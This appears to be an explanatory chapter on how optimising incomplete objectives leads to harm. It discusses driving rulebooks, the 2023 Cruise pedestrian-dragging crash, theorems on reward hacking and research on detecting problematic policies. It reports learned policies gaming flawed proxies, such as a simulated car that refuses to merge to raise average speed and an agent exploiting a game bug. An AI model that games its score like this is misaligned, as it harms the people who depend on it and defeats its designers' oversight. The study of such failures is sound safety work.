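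### Ranking the rules

A car also has to follow rules that sometimes conflict, such as staying in its lane and keeping clear of obstacles. If a weighted sum is used to resolve these conflicts, a large enough gain in travel time can outweigh a danger, as it did for the delivery robot when somebody opened the gate. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules instead.

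In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. If the rules are in strict order, the car chooses the outcome with the lowest score on the top rule. It uses the next rule only to break ties, and so on down the list. For example, a car that meets an obstacle in its lane might have four options:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Path |
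|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Go round it | 0 | 1 | 0 | Long |
| Go round it widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose the top rule is not to get blocked and the lowest is to keep the path short. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, the car squeezes past an obstacle within its lane, whereas the opposite ranking makes it leave the lane to go round. The rules and scores are the same in both cases, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which ranking to change.

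Rulebooks also work when every option is bad. Once a collision is unavoidable, no plan satisfies a constraint of zero collisions, so the constraint can't be used to choose between plans. Censi and colleagues would score a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it can't stop in time. Rulebooks can also represent responsibility, by giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those that others cause. A car with that ranking hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into oncoming traffic. The ranking is a moral choice, and Censi and colleagues would like national regulations to set such priorities after public debate.

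When outcomes are uncertain and the top rule in a strict ranking scores the probability of a collision, the best option is usually to stay parked, because no benefit under a lower rule can make up for even a tiny risk. A designer can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal. But choosing that threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk, much like choosing the crash penalty in a weighted sum.

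Adding a rule later is also risky. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule at the bottom of the list leaves all existing strict preferences unchanged, whereas one placed higher can overturn them. A forgotten safety criterion usually belongs near the top, so adding it can change what the car does in situations that engineers have already tested, and they need to test those situations again.

### The Cruise collision

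A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much harm a sensible rule, such as pulling over after a crash, can do in the wrong situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and causing serious injuries.

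Pulling over is usually a good idea after a minor collision, because a car that stays in traffic may cause another one. The industry calls the stopped state that this manoeuvre is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He reconstructed the crash from the two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

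| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
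| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise says the main cause of the dragging was a wrong classification. The taxi registered a side impact, which called for pulling over, when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, since the taxi was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move. So the taxi had a suitable response available but failed to select it.

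But the misclassification was so harmful only because the taxi lacked a further criterion, one that would have kept it still while it had lost track of a person it had just hit. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote operators connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least their permission to move. Waiting for them would have meant a short delay in the outermost lane, which matters little when someone may be under the car.

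Cruise recalled the software in November. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that the recall covered 950 vehicles and that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* says that pulling over in these circumstances could increase the risk of injury. The recall notice describes the situation quite precisely, but it was written only after someone had been hurt in it.

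The dragging might have continued for up to 30 metres. It ended early because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's body and the taxi detected that it wasn't moving properly, although it never recognised that anyone was there. A general check that the car is moving as commanded limited a harm that the specific rules had not prevented. Such checks are useful because designers don't have to foresee the cause of a problem.

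Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable, but Koopman reports Exponent's finding that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, which would have required an instant response. With the half-second response time from the following-distance example, braking would have begun 0.28 seconds before impact, almost exactly when the taxi did send the command. Reacting earlier was therefore more important than reacting faster. The taxi's own predictions showed the pedestrian and the other car on a possible collision course 4.8 seconds before impact, but it did not account for a collision between them. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through such an impact, but slowing down beside a person stranded in traffic wouldn't have required such tracking.

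### The case for learning to drive

No team can foresee every situation in which a good rule does harm, which is one of the best arguments for learning from experience. Knox and colleagues favour this approach even though they criticise published reward functions. Once self-driving cars are common, they will record an enormous amount of driving, which reinforcement learning can use to keep improving a policy. Engineers who write every decision by hand can't work at that scale, and behavioural cloning, which trains a car to copy recorded driving, does not optimise the resulting policy any further.

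A fleet's accident record can also count in favour of a learned planner. It includes accidents whose causes nobody had listed, so it partly makes up for an incomplete set of criteria. But the worst accidents are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A planner as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. After 90 million miles, the chance falls to 5 per cent, so a clean record over that distance is reasonable evidence that the planner is safer than a human. Showing that it is a thousand times safer, which is their target, would take tens of billions of miles.

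They add that miles on empty roads are weak evidence, and that any change to the planning software means starting the count again. This seems too strict, since most changes affect only some situations, but the evidence about those situations does have to be collected again. Minor collisions and interventions by safety drivers are more frequent than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. But they are a less reliable guide to the rare and difficult cases, because a car can have few minor incidents and still handle those cases badly.

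Designers can combine learning with rules. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn the customary distance from obstacles in each city while fixed safety rules stay at the top of its rulebook. They claim that such a car can adapt without ever compromising safety, even if someone feeds it misleading data. This is true only for dangers that the fixed rules cover, so designers still have to choose those rules well.

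The Cruise taxi shows what can happen when no such rule overrides a learned prediction. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a machine learning model predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She did, but she got only as far as the next lane. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone on a crossing. If a rule to slow down had overridden the prediction, the taxi would have been going slower when she was thrown back into its path.

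## Why a larger set of actions makes a missing criterion matter more

A missing criterion does harm only when the optimiser selects a plan that violates it. For the Cruise taxi, pulling over after a crash was such a plan. A system with more actions usually has more such plans, but it selects one only if that plan scores higher than all the others.

### The odds of selecting a harmful plan

A robot with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, plans. Adding a fifth move raises this to 9,765,625, so an engineer who had checked every old plan would have checked only about 11 per cent of the new total. The best available score can't fall when the set grows, because all the old plans are still in it, but the number of near misses under the best-scoring plan can rise or fall.

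Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the score ignores, as the schoolyard route was. The scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, and those of harmful plans follow the same curve shifted up by six standard deviations. The optimiser compares some number of randomly drawn plans and selects the one with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is harmful | Average score of the best ordinary plan | Chance that the selected plan is harmful |
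|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | 62% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 4.4 | Over 99.9% |

The third column is in standard deviations above the mean. A typical harmful plan scores 6, so the optimiser usually chooses a harmful plan if there is one. With 10 plans, the operator is safe because there is probably no harmful plan to choose, but a set of 100,000 plans contains about ten harmful ones.

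If harm instead brings no advantage, every plan is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of selecting a harmful one is 1 in 10,000 however many plans the optimiser compares. With an advantage of one standard deviation, the chance rises from about 0.03 per cent among 10 plans to about 0.5 per cent among 100,000. If harmful plans score one standard deviation lower than ordinary ones, perhaps because a collision also delays the parcel, a larger search is safer. The chance then falls from about 1 in 66,000 among 10 plans to about 1 in 1.3 million among 100,000.

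A large action space is therefore dangerous only when harm and score go together.

### Why harm often raises the score

The delivery robot can slow down at blind corners, wait for pedestrians and keep well away from them, but all of these precautions take time. If the score counts only time, leaving them out raises a plan's score and also makes the plan dangerous.

Wang and Huang (2026) model this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. A system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns to each, and its evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers want, drives the system's behaviour. The system gives an aspect that the evaluation leaves out only 1 − λ of the weight the designers would give it.

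For example, suppose that speed and care matter equally, that quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the evaluation covers only speed. It is then best to split effort equally. The robot instead shifts effort towards speed until a little more effort on either would add the same amount to its own weighted total. It spends 80 per cent of its effort on speed when λ = 0.5 and 99 per cent when λ = 0.9. Speed gets too much effort only because care has lost part of its weight, not because the evaluation overrates speed.

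The effect is weaker when the same effort serves both aims. A robot with well-maintained brakes can approach corners faster and also stop sooner for a child. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion, but point out that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect.

They also consider what happens when designers give an AI system more software tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that can affect each other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050.

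Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools are added, but their proof shows only that some neglect exists whenever the evaluation is incomplete. It does not show that the neglect grows with the number of unchecked aspects, many of which may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score for the whole task can't solve the problem, because a single number carries so little information. This seems wrong as a general claim, since a score that weighted every aspect correctly would leave nothing to exploit, although nobody can supply such a score while a criterion is missing.

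### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how severe this neglect can be. In its model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy objective rewards only some of these attributes.

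Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy score, so the state couldn't have been final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The table shows one path the system could take if revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the floor is zero.

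| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, but the true total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. A designer who checked the system only during the first half would see both improve and might conclude that the proxy was sound.

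An attribute can reach its floor without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and in the example the final loss is only 1.9 points. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for people. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while what it displaces becomes more valuable.

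The second condition depends on the action space. A robot that can only change its route can reduce a pedestrian's safety by a limited amount. If it can also change its speed, mount the pavement and switch off its horn, it can reduce the pedestrian's safety further, even though the proxy objective is the same.

The theorems do not cover every missing criterion. An attribute that doesn't compete for anything, such as the robot's colour, can remain unchanged. A system that stops optimising early may also stop while the outcome is still good.

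Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the system to leave unmentioned attributes as they are, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is to change the proxy as the world changes, so that it always contains the attributes where a little more resource would do the most good. In the table, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement, because a little extra attention to them at that point adds seven times as much to the true total as the same attention to the other two. At 5 each, extra attention adds the same amount for all four attributes, and the designers should stop.

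This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. The designers must also know which attributes are missing from the score to compare their value. The method therefore helps with attributes that are too impractical to include in the score, but not with those that nobody has thought of.

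### When an incomplete score is still safe to optimise

Some incomplete scores do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is the case. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

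If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. It still omits the kitchen, but the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy includes.

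Whether the omission matters depends on what the robot can do. If it can clean only one room per visit, even the attic-only proxy is unhackable, since no other room is worth more to the owner than the attic. If it can clean more than one, adding a cellar worth 1 point gives it new actions that make the proxy counting the attic and the bedroom hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher on that proxy than cleaning the kitchen and the cellar, even though cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much to the owner.

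Allowing the robot to act at random has the same effect even without a cellar. If it cleans the attic on half its visits and otherwise does nothing, its proxy score and true score both average 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen gives a lower proxy score, 0, but a higher true score, 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Outside that second case, a proxy is therefore hackable if it lacks a criterion that changes the ranking of any policies.

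The reason is geometric. To score a policy, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted, and add up the results. These visit counts place each policy at a point in a space, and each reward function has a direction in which its score rises fastest. Suppose one score rises fastest towards the north and the other towards the north-east. A step that goes mostly west and slightly north raises the first score and lowers the second. Unless the two directions are the same, there is always a step like this, and a small enough one stays inside the open set.

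The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies whose scores are within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. If the set of policies is finite, as the set of all deterministic policies is in a finite world, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks policies differently from the true reward. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line.

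The case of exactly two policies shows why the correction is needed. Any reward that distinguishes between them ranks one above the other, so it either agrees with the true reward or reverses it, and no proxy of the kind claimed exists. A third policy off the line makes such a proxy possible, because the proxy can treat two policies as equal and still rank the third correctly. The correction doesn't affect the first theorem.

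The second theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may still be unsafe. There may also be very little room to simplify the reward. Skalse and colleagues looked at every strict ranking that a reward function could produce in a world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. In each ranking, a simpler reward could treat only one particular pair of policies as equal without making all four equal.

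### When the predictions are wrong

A system that plans ahead also needs a model of what its actions will do, and errors in this model can reverse a ranking just as a missing criterion can. In the example of the collapsed bridge, the main road was better than the long way round according to the map, but worse in the real town.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability for such cases much as it is defined for reward functions. Two models of the world are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. The paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The encouraging theorem about rewards on finite sets has no counterpart for models, because the paper gives an example of three policies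 that every possible model ranks the same way.

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities, which means the biggest difference between the predicted and true chance of any outcome, for any action in any state. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, so that the model and reality may not both favour opposite policies by more than ε. The safe horizon is

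H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H, where γ is the discount factor. For example, a horizon of 10 steps corresponds to γ = 0.9.

For example, if the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) and the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01), the safe horizon is 11 steps. That is 1.1 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps in these two cases.

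New actions can shorten the safe horizon. Since δ is the worst error over all actions, adding an action can raise it but never lower it. If the car gains an unfamiliar manoeuvre whose results the model predicts less well, raising δ to 0.04, the safe horizon falls from 11 steps to 6. The formula cannot guarantee a longer horizon without more information, because beyond this one some pair of models produces a reversal larger than ε, though most pairs may do much better.

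In practice, δ is hard to know. A designer can measure the model's average error on recorded data, but the formula uses the worst error, which may be in a state that wasn't recorded. The safe horizon also doesn't account for missing criteria, because both models use the same reward.

### Extreme plans and their neighbours

The highest-scoring plan often lies at an extreme of what is possible and looks strange to the people who wrote the score. Writers on AI alignment call this problem edge instantiation. Suppose the operator tells the delivery robot to stay at least a metre from people and otherwise to save time. The fastest plan may pass everyone at exactly one metre and at top speed. The operator probably wanted the robot to slow down and leave more room, but the instructions don't give that plan a higher score.

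Capping the score doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the robot earns 1 point if the parcel arrives within 20 minutes and nothing extra for arriving sooner. The main road takes 14 minutes and is on time on 99 per cent of trips. The route through the schoolyard takes 8 minutes, which leaves more time to make up for delays, and is on time on 99.9 per cent. The optimiser still chooses the schoolyard, because it now maximises the probability of arriving on time.

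If the operator bans the harmful plan that the optimiser chose, the optimiser will typically switch to another harmful plan that scores only slightly lower. In the earlier calculation with 100,000 plans, about ten are harmful. Banning the top one leaves about nine, and the best of those scores about 7.0 on average, compared with 7.5 for the banned plan and 4.4 for the best ordinary one. On average, the operator would have to ban about nine plans before the optimiser chose an ordinary one. With all 1,048,576 plans of the ten-step robot, the operator would have to ban about 90.

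The plan that replaces a banned one is often very similar to it, because whatever made the banned plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. This is known as the nearest unblocked strategy. If the operator bans the path across the schoolyard, the robot may cut through the school car park. If the operator then bans all school property, the robot may use the pavement outside the gate.

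Bans work when they cover every harmful plan at once, as deleting a road does in pathfinding. A designer can check all nine squares in noughts and crosses and be certain that no other square is equivalent to the banned one, but nobody can list everything in a city that resembles driving through a group of children. For driving in a city, a limit on near misses is much better than a list of forbidden places, because it also covers places the operator has never considered.

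An incident report can therefore lead to a repair that is too narrow. Cruise's recall notice described a pedestrian low on the ground, but a broader rule against moving after losing track of a person would also cover a cyclist trapped beside the car. When nobody can state the broader rule, a system can instead select only from plans that people already accept, as quantilizers and similar methods do.

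### Whether an optimiser would find the bad plan

These results all concern what is possible. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Their definition also counts policies that have a low proxy score and a high true one. As they say, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score ranks that policy too low.

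The person approving a system usually wants to know only whether the optimised policy is worse than the one already in use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired with feedback can be unhackable when the comparison includes only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. The proxy may still rank thousands of other pairs in the wrong order, but those errors don't affect the approval decision.

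The selection arithmetic also depends on its assumptions, especially the bell curve. Very high scores are so rare under a bell curve that few ordinary plans can outscore a harmful plan with a head start of six standard deviations. If scores instead follow an exponential distribution, very high scores are much more common, and the best of 100,000 ordinary plans averages about 11 standard deviations above the mean. With the same head start for harmful plans, the chance of selecting one then levels off at about 4 per cent as the set grows, instead of approaching certainty. A large action space therefore doesn't make harm inevitable, although 4 per cent is still about 400 times the share of harmful plans in the set.

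The calculation also treats plans as independent draws, but real plans share many actions and have similar scores. A million plans that differ only trivially may give the optimiser little more choice than a hundred distinct ones. But one new action can make many new plans possible, all with the same unscored harm. Asking what a new action allows the system to neglect is therefore more useful than counting plans.

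An unusually high score can be a warning. In the bell-curve example, an operator who knew how ordinary plans score would expect the best of 100,000 to reach about 4.4, but would see it reach about 7.5. When adding an action raises the best score by a large amount, someone should find out where the gain comes from before using the policy. The robot may have found a shorter route, which is a real improvement, or it may be waiting less often for pedestrians, which means the score was missing a criterion.

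A weak search may also miss the harmful plans, but only until engineers train the system for longer or improve the search. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and true scores rose together until the true score suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A good record under weak optimisation is therefore poor evidence that the system will be safe under stronger optimisation. Only experiments can show how often the collapse occurs.

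## Experiments that widen what an optimiser can do

To test whether a wider choice makes a flawed score more dangerous, an experimenter must expand what an optimiser can do, keep the score fixed, and measure how the true reward changes. One way is to add actions or allow finer control over existing ones. Another is to keep the same actions and improve the search by using a larger neural network, training for longer or comparing more candidates. The earlier arguments about large action spaces concern the actions themselves, but most of the evidence comes from varying the search, which is easier.

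### Nine flawed scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of reward misspecification, using reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars, while the others follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules each day. In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river full of enemies.

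Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy objectives for these environments. They trained policies on the proxies and then measured the true reward separately.

| Environment | What the designers want | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | The same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
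| Traffic | The same | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | The same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
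| Riverraid | Points | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost to the patient | Scores health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The last two columns show what happened as Pan and colleagues enlarged the networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them it dropped sharply at a particular size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning of these drops.

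A proxy with a "No" in the table can still cause harm. The Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement caused no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### Finer control of the same car

Only one of their tests changes the action space. In the traffic simulation, it rounds the acceleration that the policy chooses to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε. For example, if a car can speed up or brake by at most 3 m/s², steps of 1 leave it 7 choices and steps of 0.1 leave it 61. Over ten decisions, the coarser grid allows 282 million plans and the finer one allows about 700 million billion. The finer grid includes every plan on the coarser one, so switching to it adds plans without removing any.

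Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

This is the closest experimental match to the claim that larger action spaces are more dangerous, but it doesn't fit the explanation very well. In the selection arithmetic, a larger set does harm because it contains a harmful plan with a higher score, whereas here the proxy score hardly changed. Perhaps many policies were nearly tied on the proxy, and finer control led training to one that was worse in other ways. Coarse steps may also have helped by accident, because they round small, jerky corrections to zero and the true reward penalises acceleration. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

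Better information had a similar effect. In the epidemic simulation, Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, which gave the policy more accurate information about the spread of infection. Its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

Finer steps also add no new kind of action. For example, being able to brake at 1.3 m/s² as well as at 1 and 2 does not let a car mount the pavement. The result is therefore evidence, from one simulation, that precision can hurt when the score is flawed. It does not show what adding a new manoeuvre would do.

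### A car that stops on the slip road

The clearest failure came from the proxy that rewards average speed. The policy controls some of the cars that have to merge from a slip road onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger ones stopped their cars and never merged.

Stopping scores better because it raises the average speed, even though it lengthens the average journey. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road, all with 3 kilometres to go. If the car on the slip road merges, every car travels at 25 metres per second and takes two minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed across all 21 cars rises to 28.6. But if the stopped car needs 20 minutes to complete its trip, the average journey rises to about two and a half minutes. The longer the car waits, the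 longer the average journey becomes, but the average speed stays at 28.6 however long it waits.

Every network in this experiment could stop the car, because braking was always in the action space. The larger networks differed only in learning to use it, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of better search within a fixed action space. A company that approved the small network and then switched to a larger one, with the same score and the same controls, would have deployed a system with this failure.

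Two of the other failures are more debatable. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before intensive care wards filled up, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from restricting people who see no emergency. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Many patients would pay the difference, and the true reward falls only for those who can't afford it.

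### Flaws that did no harm

In the game Riverraid, the true reward is the game score, while the proxy rewards the plane for surviving and penalises it for shooting. Larger networks steered better, fired less and survived longer. They also scored more points, because the plane earns points at each checkpoint it passes. Better steering therefore increased both rewards. However, some agents found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without playing.

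A positive correlation with the true reward on ordinary behaviour is not enough to show that a proxy is harmless. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a barely trained policy and 30 runs of a fully trained one. The proxies with very high correlation caused no trouble, and the one environment with a negative correlation, the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, was among the worst. But most of the proxies that failed were clearly positively correlated with the true reward.

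### Spotting a bad policy without the true reward

In real use, people may not be able to measure the true reward until a policy has already caused harm. Pan and colleagues therefore set a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not outstanding, and must decide whether an unfamiliar policy is acceptable or problematic.

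Their detectors run the unfamiliar policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for each action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, then take its average or range over the run. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

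| Task | Problematic / acceptable policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of journey time | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political costs ignored | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

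Each detector does little better than guessing on at least one task, and none is best on every task. Someone who doesn't know what the score leaves out won't know which detector to choose. The two averages nearly fail on the task with the stopped car, though any onlooker would notice that the car had stopped.

The samples are also small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to rank, so 81 per cent means 17 ranked correctly. One author assigned the labels and left out the ambiguous policies, which probably made the task easier. The detectors also measure how unusual a policy is, and more data would not change the fact that real improvements are unusual too. A high suspicion score is a good reason to examine a policy more closely, but approving a policy because it scored low would be poorly justified.

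### Drawing more answers from the same model

Changing a network's size or training changes many things at once. Best-of-n selection, used with language models, is a cleaner experiment. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer, so its rating is a proxy for human preference. Raising n enlarges the search without changing the language model, the reward model or the set of possible answers.

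Researchers measure the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely an answer is after selection with how likely it was before. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. The usual formula for best-of-n is

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from describing each answer by u, the share of ordinary answers that rate below it. A single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1, whereas the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between these densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the divergence is its average over selected answers. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each further unit takes almost three times as many answers.

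Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many answers are sampled. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that repeats are rare. A large n therefore doesn't prove that the search was wide, just as a million nearly identical plans give an optimiser little choice.

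The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. Its choices trained smaller proxy models, and Gao and colleagues then selected answers by proxy and checked them against the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, following

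R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = α/2β. Suppose, for example, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and is down to 0.66 with 60,000. They had fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000 before testing it at 60,000, where it held.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered much less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes, but the result contrasts with the highway merge, where size decided the outcome. They also acknowledge that the gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

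### How far the search can safely go

A newer experiment avoids the stand-in by using questions that have right answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers from a small Llama model and counted how often the selected one was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the extra searching cut accuracy from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

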